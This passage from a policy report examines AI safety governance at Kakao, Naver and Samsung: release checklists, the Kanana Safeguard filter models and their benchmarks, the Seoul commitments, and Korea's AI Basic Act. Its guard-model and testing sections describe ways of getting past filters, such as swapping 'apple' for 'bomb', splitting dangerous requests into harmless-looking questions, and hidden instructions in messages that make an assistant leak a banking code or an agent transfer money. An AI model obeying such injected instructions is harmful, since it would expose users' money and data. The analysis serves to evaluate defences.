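Before an affiliate launches or updates an AI service, its technology or AI lead completes the checklist. Lawyers review it and the affiliate's chief executive signs it. The affiliate then files it with a group-wide subcommittee on technology ethics, which had ten member companies in 2024.

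Kakao says every affiliate must pass the checklist before deployment, which is the closest thing it has to a rule for stopping a release. However, it does not publish the pass mark, and it says the subcommittee stores the completed forms but does not mention it approving them. Each affiliate's chief executive therefore appears to make the final decision on that affiliate's product. The signature still has some value, because a chief executive who has signed a form about bias cannot easily claim later that nobody raised the subject.

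The subcommittee was also fairly close to the products, since its chair in 2024, Lee Sang-ho, was a leader at Kanana X. By July 2026, Kim Se-woong was chair and the subcommittee had added a panel of seven outside advisers (Lee, 2026, *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*). The advisers include Kim Myung-ju, the director of the AISI, and specialists in law, philosophy and children's rights. Kakao promised to use their advice in its internal policies and to make the panel's activities public. Their role is to advise on ethical standards, not to inspect models before release.

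### What the published policy leaves out

Neither the ethics report nor the technical guide sets a threshold, lists intolerable outcomes or specifies a finding that would oblige Kakao to hold a model back. Executives approve releases, so they can presumably also refuse them.

Under ASF Beta, Naver would have to withhold the pathogen assistant until safeguards reduced the risk. At Kakao, staff would identify the danger, assess it and propose a response, and the executives would decide. They might well withhold the assistant on the same terms, but Kakao has not committed to doing so.

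KakaoBank, a Kakao affiliate, has gone further than Kakao by rating each AI model as high, medium or low risk. Medium- and high-risk models must meet a list of standards, which is voluntary for low-risk models. The bank's chief AI governance officer must also approve any high-risk model. The method is not specific to banking, although a bank has more experience grading risk than a messenger company does. Kakao could use similar grades in Kakao ASI and state what each one means for a release.

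Kakao may have more detailed rules than these. It published a separate article on Kakao ASI in its monthly Tech Ethics series, and the AI Safety team's duties include updating the policy. The technical guide mentions events of May 2025 and still describes the same three parts, so the basic design seems to have lasted.

### How the guard models work

Kakao has published much more about its filters than about its release decisions. On 27 May 2025, it released three guard models, called Kanana Safeguard, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially (Kakao, 2025).

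| Model | What it detects | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation | The user's message, alone or with the AI's answer |
| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | Requests involving adult material, professional advice, personal information or intellectual property | The user's message |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | Attempts to override the AI's instructions or extract its hidden ones | The user's message |

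The guard models sit between the user and the main model and can check both requests and answers. Kakao's *AI’s self-protection system*, another chapter of the technical guide, explains why checking only the answers is not enough. A user can ask for bomb-making instructions and tell the model to write "apple" instead of "bomb". The answer could then pass a filter as a harmless text about apples, but a filter that reads the request can detect the substitution.

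Checking only the requests also fails, because the same request can get a good or a bad answer. When someone asks how to steal a friend's belongings, Kanana Safeguard rates the exchange as safe if the AI refuses and unsafe if the AI suggests waiting until the friend has left the room.

Every check takes time and money, so Kakao kept the models small. The first two have 8 billion parameters and the Prompt model has 2.1 billion. Each replies with a single code that means "safe" or identifies the type of risk, which is much faster than writing out an explanation.

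Kakao warns that a "safe" result from Kanana Safeguard means only that the text fits none of the model's categories. Biological weapons have no category of their own, so the model would have to classify a question about growing a pathogen as crime to flag it. The models also do not retain earlier messages, according to the hosting company Featherless AI. A user could split a dangerous request into several harmless-looking questions, and a filter that checks them one at a time might pass them all.

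### How Kakao trained them

The main difficulty was a shortage of Korean examples. Kakao wrote most of the training data for the three models itself, with professional labellers. Work on data took up more than 90% of the Prompt model's development time.

For that model, the developers first collected attacks in English, Chinese and other languages and used a large language model to translate them. But the attacks worked on the translation model, which stopped translating properly. The developers switched to older translation software, which does not follow instructions, but it sometimes changed the wording so much that the Korean version was no longer an attack. They then used a language model to find these cases, and retranslated or deleted them. Foreign collections had few attempts to extract hidden instructions, so specialists wrote some by hand and a language model generated more.

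A strict filter catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent messages. For the Prompt model, Kakao decided that blocking an innocent user was worse than missing an attack, so at launch it set the model to raise few false alarms. Some attacks would get through, but Kanana Safeguard could still catch a harmful answer before it reached the user.

That choice is reasonable for a chatbot, whose harm is mostly in the text it produces, but riskier for an agent. If a hidden instruction makes an agent transfer money, its message to the user afterwards may be polite, and checking the wording then is too late to stop the transfer. For agents, Kakao would need to filter the web pages and messages the agent reads, and check each action before the agent takes it.

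### How accurate are the guard models?

Kakao claimed in its press release that Kanana Safeguard beat leading global models in Korean, but gave no figures. Featherless AI's model pages list F1 scores, which combine precision (P), the share of flagged messages that are really risky, and recall (R), the share of risky messages that the model flags. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect model scores 1.

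The main model scored 0.946 on Kakao's internal Korean test, according to Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard 8B*. Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* lists a score of 0.926 for Siren, compared with 0.862 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, 0.692 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for Google's ShieldGemma.

An F1 score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Siren's 0.926 could mean that both are 0.926 and it misses about 7% of risky messages, or that precision is 0.99 and recall is 0.87, and it misses 13%. The comparison also favours Kakao, which wrote both the categories and the test. For example, Siren screens for requests that Korea's youth protection law restricts, and foreign developers had little reason to train their models on that law. The result is good evidence that Siren applies Kakao's rules better than its rivals do, but weaker evidence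 that it is a better filter in general.

Results from outside Kakao are lower. The developer Mozilla.ai tested the guard model on general datasets not designed for Korean and published the scores on a documentation page, *Kanana Safeguard*. On four datasets of harmful and harmless text, F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.86. These results do not refute Kakao's figure, because a drop is natural for a model trained mainly on Korean.

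The false alarms are more worrying. XSTest is a benchmark that includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The model wrongly flagged 49% of these questions, and 59% of those in OR-Bench, a similar collection. The testers chose the questions to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer errors. But someone writing a crime novel or studying the history of a war may ask many questions like these.

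Guard models can mistake harmless Korean phrases for harmful ones. *K-SafeGuard*, MarkrAI's page for a competing guard model, gives the example of *mayak gimbap*, literally "drug gimbap", an addictively tasty rice roll. MarkrAI attributes such errors to training on translated English. Kakao relies on its own Korean data, which should help prevent them, and MarkrAI built its model on one of Kakao's.

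Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, has a guard model with only 2 billion parameters that outperforms Kakao's Kanana Safeguard on several general benchmarks, according to Featherless AI's *SGuard-ContentFilter-2B-v1*.

In November 2025, Kakao said that its major AI services ran its Kanana Safeguard filter (Kakao, 2025). In June 2026, it agreed to make the filter available to other companies on KT Cloud's platform, along with its systems for safety evaluation and red teaming (Kakao, 2026). Neither announcement includes figures on how many messages the filter blocks in KakaoTalk or how many of those blocks are mistakes. These would be more informative than another benchmark because they would come from actual use by the people the filter is supposed to protect.

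### The Kanana-2 safety test

Kakao published its own comparison of whole models on 18 August 2026. It had tested two small models, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct, against models of similar size from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reported these overall scores, where higher is better:

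| Kakao model's size | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The questions came from AssurAI, a Korean safety benchmark that Kakao built with KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body. AssurAI has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories. Kakao regrouped these categories into five: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. A language model graded the answers against fixed criteria.

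The lead over Qwen is clear, but the smaller lead over Gemma may be due to chance. If each score were the share of 9,560 answers that passed, a gap of 0.02 would be about three times the standard error, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But AssurAI also includes images and audio, which text models cannot handle, so the models were probably tested on fewer questions. With 2,000 questions, the same gap would be only about 1.4 times the standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

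A language model is a sensible grader for thousands of answers because it is cheap and applies the same criteria every time, but it can also repeat the same mistake. If it gives higher scores to polite refusals in natural Korean, it may reward Kanana for its style, and asking more questions would not remove the bias. Kakao could check for this by having people grade a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

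Another reason for caution is that Kakao helped build the benchmark, tested its own models on it, chose the models to compare them with and ran the scoring. Its developers knew what AssurAI covers and could have prepared their models for it, even without training on the questions. There is no evidence that they did anything improper, and a Korean company may be better at handling Korean topics. The result would be much more convincing if the TTA or the AISI repeated the test.

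Even if the scores are accurate, they are of little use for judging Kakao's larger models. Kanana-2 did no better at 3 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, while Gemma did slightly worse at the larger size and Qwen did better. Because there is no consistent pattern between the two small sizes, nobody can predict the result for Kakao's largest model, which has 155 billion parameters.

There is also no public evidence that the test affected the models' release. Kakao released both models on 28 July, three weeks before it announced the scores. Its AI safety leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, described the evaluation as a check in advance, so staff may have had the results before the release. But Kakao has not published a minimum score, so outsiders cannot tell whether 0.60, or any score, would have delayed the models.

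Kakao said in August that it would extend routine pre-release testing to all its public models, and widen the tests to cover agents and models that handle images and sound. Kim (2026) reported in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* that Kakao designed Kanana-2 partly for agents, which makes testing them more urgent than testing image and sound models. Grading written answers will not be enough to test agents. For a shopping agent, testers would have to build a simulated shop and count the wrong purchases.

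## Have Naver and Samsung done what they promised in Seoul?

Naver came much closer than Samsung to doing what it promised in Seoul. It issued ASF Beta almost eight months before the February 2025 deadline in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ASF Beta covered biochemical weapons and loss of control, but set no measurable thresholds. Samsung published a framework around the deadline, but it dealt with everyday faults and attacks that affect the AI on Samsung's devices. Naver has since lost some of its lead, because ASF 2.0 omits several things the company promised.

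### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or household appliance instead of on company servers. Samsung wants to protect users' privacy, keep its systems reliable and reduce the risk of malicious attacks. It divides this work into two processes, one for governing data and models and one for testing.

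Staff plan what data they need, assess its quality and risks, monitor its collection, verify the result and register the dataset. They then track it with a data card, a standard record of what the dataset contains. They keep similar cards for models, work through a checklist of safety principles, and assess each model's fairness, transparency and accountability. If a phone's photo search labelled women doctors as nurses, these records would help engineers find the data that caused the error.

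Testing has four phases. If Samsung built a feature that summarises text messages, an attacker could send a message with a hidden instruction to reveal a banking code.

1. In planning, evaluators and developers decide which threats matter, here a hostile text message, and set the goals, scope and resources of the test.
2. In analysis and design, they choose public benchmarks and other models for comparison, and write the hostile messages.
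3. In evaluation and testing, they attack the feature by hand and automatically, in a separate environment so that the attacks cannot disturb the live product. They send interim reports to the developers.
4. In operation and maintenance, developers respond to the final report by choosing a fix, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one. The evaluators then test again.

Samsung explains how it runs a test more concretely than either of Naver's frameworks does. The retest is a good rule, since a fix for one attack often fails against a reworded version. But Samsung doesn't say what result would be bad enough to delay a product. If the feature still revealed the code in one attack out of fifty, the evaluators would report it and the developers would look for another fix, but Samsung could sell the phone in the meantime without breaking any written rule.

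The benchmarks cover toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. Samsung does not mention weapons or loss of control. A separate Samsung web page, *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, comes closest to addressing severe misuse by listing "dangerous information" among the generative AI risks the company tests for. Samsung does not define the term, but it would presumably include instructions for growing a pathogen.

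Samsung's AI Strategy Team runs the framework with other departments and updates the processes when laws change. According to the ethics page, the team also sits on an AI Governance Council with research and compliance staff. The council takes important issues to a committee that the chief executive chairs, but Samsung does not specify which findings must reach the committee or whether it approves releases.

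### Which promise does Samsung say it kept?

Samsung's framework is undated. Samsung writes on its ethics page that it attended the Paris summit in February 2025 and "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing the framework.

This is odd, because the Commitments called for a framework and the Pledge did not. Samsung does not name the Commitments on the page, although the British government lists the company as a signatory.

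Perhaps whoever wrote the page confused two texts that Samsung agreed to on consecutive days. But the Pledge is also much easier to satisfy, and Samsung's four phases meet the Pledge's terms on internal testing.

Samsung last updated its ethics page on 26 June 2026, sixteen months after the Paris summit. There, it still presents the February 2025 framework as its response to Seoul and mentions no later version. If Samsung has since written a policy on severe risks, it does not mention that policy on the page.

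### The eight commitments, one by one

The table compares Samsung's text with two Naver documents, the *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), which Naver now calls ASF Beta, and the *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). "Met" means the company put the substance of the commitment in writing, and "partly met" means it put only some of it in writing. The grades apply to the texts, not to what the companies do in practice.

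| Commitment | Samsung | Naver, ASF Beta | Naver, ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Partly met: "Each AI model undergoes a safety assessment", but for everyday harms | Met: assesses risks "at all stages", and frontier AI every three months | Partly met: evaluates services before and after launch, with no rule for models in training |
| II. Set thresholds for severe risk | Absent: compares a model with "reference models", with no pass mark | Partly met: rates the need for safeguards as low or high, with no measure for either | Absent: checks that a service "meets our safety standards", which it does not publish |
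| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the threshold | Partly met: retraining, or "selecting a more safe model to deploy" | Partly met: blocks special abilities or limits them to authorised users, but does not mention securing weights | Partly met: "safety measures suited to the service context", mostly unnamed |
| IV. Stop if safeguards are not enough | Absent: retests after a fix, but no result blocks release | Partly met: "Withhold deployment until additional safety measures are taken", but no rule for halting development | Absent: the strictest step is an impact assessment before launch and more evaluation afterwards |
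| V. Keep investing and improving | Partly met: updates processes "in response to applicable laws and regulations" | Met: promises continual updates and develops Korean safety benchmarks with partners | Met: adds newly found risks to its list and works with universities and industry on standards |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Partly met: names the team in charge, but nobody who approves a release | Met: a centre, a working group and a board that makes the final decisions | Met: three layers, again with the board at the top |
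| VII. Publish how it is doing this | Partly met: published the framework, but promises no results | Partly met: published the framework, but promises no results | Partly met: promises a regular progress report, but not to share unpublished findings with the government |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Absent: mentions no outsiders | Partly met: university partners and a public red-teaming event, but no outside check on compliance | Partly met: advice from "independent external experts" on evaluations and key decisions, but no outside check on compliance |

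Naver's ASF Beta meets three of the eight Seoul commitments and partly meets the other five. ASF 2.0 meets two, partly meets four and does not meet two. Samsung's framework partly meets five and does not meet three.

Some of these grades are debatable. A lenient reader could give ASF 2.0 partial credit for thresholds, because Naver has safety standards and decides whether each service meets them. But Naver has not published those standards, so outsiders cannot tell whether a service has breached them.

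ASF Beta only partly meets the fourth commitment. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not make it safe enough, but Naver wrote only about withholding a system from the public. A dangerous model could cause harm before its release if someone stole it or the company's own staff misused it.

Samsung would score higher on roles if the table included its ethics page, which describes the council and the chief executive's committee. It could raise its grade on the eighth commitment by adding one sentence on whether outsiders take part, even if they don't.

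Samsung's framework and ASF 2.0 both lack the second and fourth commitments, on thresholds and stopping, which matter most. The other commitments cover steps a company might take for any kind of software, such as assigning roles, testing the product and publishing a policy. Counting cells in the table therefore makes the two documents look closer to the Commitments than they are.

The timing favours Naver, because ASF Beta was in force at the deadline and Naver could change its approach afterwards if it gave reasons. It gave reasons for what it added in ASF 2.0, but not for what it removed.

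### Where METR places the two companies

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, is an index of what the 20 signatories have published. It lists 12 companies with published policies, including Naver, and six that have not published a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, METR writes that IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung "has published an on-device AI Safety Framework".

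METR does not say why it keeps Samsung off the main list. It is probably because the index is for frameworks meant to manage severe risks, and Samsung's on-device framework covers bias and reliability. An older copy of the index listed Nvidia among the companies that had published nothing. METR later moved Nvidia to the main list but did not change Samsung's entry.

Naver's place on the list shows only that it published the kind of policy the list covers. METR says that including a document does not mean it endorses the content, and it compiled this version of the list before Naver published ASF 2.0.

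### Why SaferAI gave Naver 10%

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the content of the 12 frameworks on METR's main list, including Naver's but not Samsung's. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The study came out in December 2025, seven months before ASF 2.0, so Naver's score is for ASF Beta.

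The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for exemplary text. One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Naver received 10%, the second-lowest score.

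| Dimension | Naver | Median | Main reasons for Naver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | Covers loss of control and biochemical weapons, but does not explain why it leaves out nuclear weapons, manipulation or AI that automates AI research. Has no process for finding unknown risks |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | Has no indicators for loss of control, and does not define how much risk is acceptable |
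| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | Describes no measures to protect models from theft and few safeguards against misuse, but has a clear schedule for evaluations |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | Gives the board the final decision, but mentions no internal audit, procedure for incidents or way for staff to raise concerns |

Naver scored 90% for its schedule for reviewing frontier AI, behind only Anthropic. It also scored 90% for having a board committee that makes the final decisions, tied with OpenAI and far ahead of the other ten companies.

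In the study's weighting, governance counts for a quarter of the total score, board-level oversight for a fifth of governance, and the board committee for half of that. The committee therefore added 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 90, or about 2.3 percentage points, to Naver's total. The review schedule added about 1.1, so two of the 65 criteria produced a third of Naver's total.

Stelling and colleagues gave much less credit for the rule against releasing an unsafe system. Naver scored 10%, worth about 0.3 points, on whether a company would stop when its safeguards fell short. They noted that Naver had not specified what its safeguards must achieve or which findings would halt development. They gave another 0.8 points for the release matrix as a decision-making procedure.

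The total is therefore a poor guide to what Naver has since given up. If SaferAI scored ASF 2.0 the same way, Naver would lose the 1.1 points for the review schedule and perhaps most of the 1.1 for its release rules. But it could gain a similar amount for its new safety centre, its promised progress reports and its use of outside experts. Its total might barely change, even though it no longer promises to withhold an unsafe system.

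A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promises. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, which includes measures the signatories never promised in Seoul, such as internal audits and whistleblower protection. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Small gaps between companies mean little because the scoring involves judgment, but Naver's distance from the median is too large to dismiss for that reason. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Removing G42 would leave the median at 18%.

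The study's larger limitation is that it measures what companies wrote, and they can do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a report on them. Naver's review schedule is one of the best in the study, but Naver has published no results from it, so it is unclear whether the company follows it.

### What other signatories managed to write

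Naver could argue that nobody knows how to write a measurable threshold, and the study gives this some support. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much uplift is meaningful.

But some companies were more specific. xAI defined the misuse it wanted to prevent as causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI set one of its thresholds at the point where a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A tester could check this by giving some novices the model and others only the older tools, then comparing their results. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful", but a tester can work out from its threshold whom to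 recruit and what to compare, which isn't possible with Naver's "high" need for safeguards.

A company that copied the best passage on every criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54%. Both Korean firms could therefore have improved their documents a great deal by using what other companies had already written.

Other signatories have also weakened their promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind replaced a fixed evaluation schedule with "regular" evaluations, much as Naver dropped its quarterly reviews. In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from its promise to pause unilaterally. The researchers accept that a company may have good reasons for such changes, but they object that outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards unless it lists the changes and explains them. ASF 2.0 does not include such a list.

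### Do the Commitments cover these companies' models?

Naver and Samsung have a good defence, because the Commitments apply only to frontier AI. A company that makes phone features, or builds services from several models, may have no frontier model to test or withhold.

This is convincing for the models inside Samsung's phones. Nobody expects a model small enough to run on a phone to rival the leading models at everything, and testing one every quarter for signs that it could disempower humanity would waste the testers' time.

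It is harder to tell whether Samsung's larger models are at the frontier. Samsung decided to let staff use other companies' models, which suggests that its own, Gauss, falls short. Samsung could confirm this by publishing benchmark scores. Its framework currently covers only on-device AI, so it excludes any model the company runs on servers.

Galaxy phones can also use models from other companies. If a feature relies on a frontier model from Google, Google's framework applies to that model, because Google signed the Commitments too. It is debatable whether Samsung "deploys" the model under the Commitments by building it into a phone. But Samsung decides whether an assistant can read a user's messages or make payments, and Google cannot assess the resulting risks alone.

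Naver has a weaker case because it called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model in 2024, and ASF Beta had defined that term much as the Commitments do. Naver could reasonably say that the leading developers have since pulled ahead. The planned size of the next HyperCLOVA X doesn't establish whether it will be a frontier model, because a large model can perform worse than a smaller, better-trained one.

Naver's own argument for ASF 2.0 further weakens the defence. Naver writes that some of the models now combined in services are external, but does not name them. If one of them is a leading model from abroad, a Naver service could have frontier abilities even if HyperCLOVA X does not. Naver would still have to decide what to do if that service helped someone grow a pathogen, even though it bought the model from another company.

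A definition that moves with the frontier is also a problem because a model that trails the leaders in 2026 could be more capable than anything the signatories had in May 2024. If a certain amount of help with a biological weapon was intolerable then, the arrival of better models did not make it safe.

The firms could reply that their models add little danger when criminals can get more help elsewhere. Some leading companies reason similarly. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. But each company's standard then depends on the others', so when one company lowers its standard, the rest have a reason to follow. The reply also holds only if the better models are equally easy to misuse. If the leading companies' models refuse to help with a pathogen and a weaker Korean model does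 not, a criminal has good reason to choose the weaker one.

Both companies chose to sign the Commitments, though they could have joined only the Business Pledge, as four other Korean companies did. Samsung was already known for phones and appliances in May 2024, so any poor fit between the Commitments and its business was clear when it signed. Its promise to publish a framework applied whether or not it had a frontier model.

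The defence therefore justifies skipping expensive tests on models that are plainly too weak to be dangerous, but the two companies should still explain in their frameworks why they think the models are too weak and what would change their minds. Cohere did part of this when it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, arguing that research on those dangers was still too immature. Stelling and colleagues criticised it for not saying what would make it reconsider, but readers can at least see the argument and dispute it. METR has drafted an example *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* for companies in this position.

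One more page could be enough for Samsung. The page could name the company's most capable model, show how far it is behind the leading models on a few public benchmarks, and state the score at which Samsung would start testing for severe risks. Naver could restore the sixfold trigger from ASF Beta, which was a version of this.

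## What does Korean law now require of these firms?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that build products on someone else's, so Naver, Kakao and Samsung would still be covered if they bought their models elsewhere. Much of the Act supports the industry, for example through research funding and training data, but three sets of duties relate to the firms' safety frameworks. These are a safety duty for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as medicine and lending, and a labelling duty for generative AI. The safety duty is the closest to what Naver and Samsung promised in Seoul, but no Korean model appears to fall under it.

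### The safety duty

The Enforcement Decree, which contains the government's detailed rules under the Act, sets three conditions for the safety duty, and a system must meet all of them. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) lists them:

1. The computing used to train the system adds up to at least 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.
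2. The system uses the most advanced technology.
3. It could have a broad and serious effect on basic rights. Other summaries of the rule add life and physical safety.

A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

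The second condition changes as the technology advances, much like the definition of frontier AI in the Seoul Commitments, so a system that meets it now could later stop meeting it.

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice with more detailed rules. BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described the draft in its response. Under the draft, the duty would fall on the developer of a qualifying system and on any company that substantially modifies a system in a way that makes it qualify. Fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model) would count toward the total. The company would have to notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. It would then have seven days from that notice to report its first response, and 15 days to report the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat.

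The rule on modifications could matter to Naver, which combines outside models in its services. If it took a foreign model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^24 of its own, the total would pass the threshold. Naver would then have to report to the ministry on risks from the original training, which it might know little about. BSA wants a company that modifies a model to be responsible only for the risks its changes create. That seems fair, but the original developer would still be exempt, so nobody would have to report on most of the training.

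BSA also objected that the draft defines incidents too loosely. Basic rights in the Korean constitution include property and free expression, so a company might not know whether a chatbot's false statement about someone was a reportable incident. This is a good argument for a clearer definition, but BSA's case for postponing the whole notice is weaker. It argued that companies would have to prepare for rules that might soon change, but if no model qualifies, few companies can have much to prepare.

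### How close is a Korean model to the threshold?

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Naver's planned HyperCLOVA X, with 500 billion parameters, is its largest model with a published size. The estimate also needs a token count. Assuming 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

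6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 operations

That is 45% of the threshold. Naver would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach it. Training Kakao's largest Kanana model, which has 155 billion parameters, on the same amount of text would take about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, or 14% of the threshold. Kakao would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with that model.

These estimates are probably high. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If Naver's model used a tenth of its parameters, its total would fall to 4.5 × 10^24. So Kakao's model is almost certainly below the threshold, while Naver's could reach it only if it used all its parameters and was trained on an unusually large amount of text. The same calculation is impossible for Samsung's Gauss without a parameter count.

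In January 2026 the ministry said that no model anywhere in the world had reached the threshold, according to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. Outsiders could not easily check this for foreign models, because leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and the statement predates the news of Naver's larger model. Even so, there is no public sign that any Naver, Kakao or Samsung model falls under the safety duty.

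### High-impact AI

The Act classifies AI as high-impact based on its use rather than its size. It lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medicine, hiring, loan screening, transport and education. The government can add others by decree, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by the American research centre CSET. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact if it could seriously affect someone's life, safety or basic rights and no person makes the final decision.

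For example, if KakaoBank let a model reject loan applications by itself, the model would be a strong candidate. If an employee made each decision after seeing the model's recommendation, it would probably not count. 경향신문 reported that a ministry official gave the same answer about hiring. The exemption makes sense when the employee really considers each case. But an employee who handles 300 recommendations a day may simply approve them all, and the applicants would lose the Act's protection even though no one had given their cases much thought.

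Companies must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, Shin & Kim list these duties:

- run a risk management plan and measures to protect users
- plan how to explain the system's results
- put people in charge of supervising it
- keep records of these measures for five years

The company must also publish the main points of its plans, its user protection measures and the supervisors' names and contact details, though it may leave out trade secrets. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, adds that companies must try to assess the AI's effect on basic rights before they put it in a product.

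Few systems legally count as high-impact so far. At a briefing in January 2026, the ministry said only vehicles with at least Level 4 automation, which can drive without a person ready to take over, met the definition, as 이 reported for SBS. Naver's ASF 2.0 reserves its highest risk rating for services in this legal category, so on the ministry's reading, few if any of Naver's search and shopping services could receive that rating.

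### Labels on generated content

The labelling duty covers ordinary products such as chatbots and image generators. A company must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must also label the service's output. For most output, the label can be one that people see or hear, or an invisible one that software can read. Realistic fakes must carry a label that users will clearly notice. Neither requirement applies when the use of AI is obvious or when a company uses the AI only internally.

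If Kakao offered a tool that draws cartoon stickers, it could put an invisible mark in each file. Under the ministry's guidelines, it would still have to tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI had made the sticker. Critics say this removes most of the benefit of an invisible mark (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). A lifelike video of a politician would need a clear label.

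Companies have found these rules hard to apply. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. 조 also quoted Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who wanted binding rules to define "significant impact" because people can judge it differently.

### Fines and the grace period

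The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Naver earned that much revenue about every 80 seconds in 2025. The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users that a service uses AI. For a missing label or a breach of the high-impact duties, it first orders the company to fix the problem, and can fine it for ignoring the order. The order is probably a stronger tool than the fine, because publicly defying the ministry would embarrass a large company.

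The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so routine fines cannot begin before 22 January 2027. Until then it will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. The duties themselves have applied since January 2026. Yoo (2025) reported for MLex, in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend them.

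### How the law compares with the Seoul promises

| | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Safety duty in the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Naver and Samsung, but not Kakao | Any company with a qualifying system |
| Systems | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced | Advanced systems above 10^26 operations that pose broad, serious risks |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company sets its own | None required |
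| If safeguards are not enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | Reduce the risk, with no stated level at which to stop |
| Who receives the results | Mainly the public | The ministry |
| Penalty | None | Fine of up to 30 million won |

The Act as a whole covers more companies and products than the Commitments, since even a small chatbot may need a label. Companies agreed in the Commitments to do more about severe dangers than the Act requires, but only the Act is enforceable.

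The law leaves a lot to the companies. For example, a general chatbot trained with 10^25 operations is below the threshold for the safety duty and outside the ten high-impact areas. If it gave a user instructions for growing a pathogen, only labelling, of the three sets of duties, would clearly apply. The company would have to tell the user that AI had written the instructions.

There is a similar gap for loss of control. The government introduced the safety duty with the possibility of uncontrollable AI in mind, according to 경향신문, but the duty doesn't apply to any known Korean model. Unless ASF Beta still applies, neither the duty nor a published company framework now requires Naver, Kakao or Samsung to check a current model for this risk.

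### Should the rules be stricter?

The government wanted the minimum regulation necessary. Ryu Je-myung, the vice science minister, compared the safety provisions to a car's brakes, in remarks that 이 reported for ZDNet Korea. He said the compute threshold was for "superintelligence-class" AI, which did not yet exist but could arrive suddenly. He argued that Korean companies would need these skills to sell abroad, because China already required labels and the European Union and California were about to. He also said the government would avoid being the first to apply any rule.

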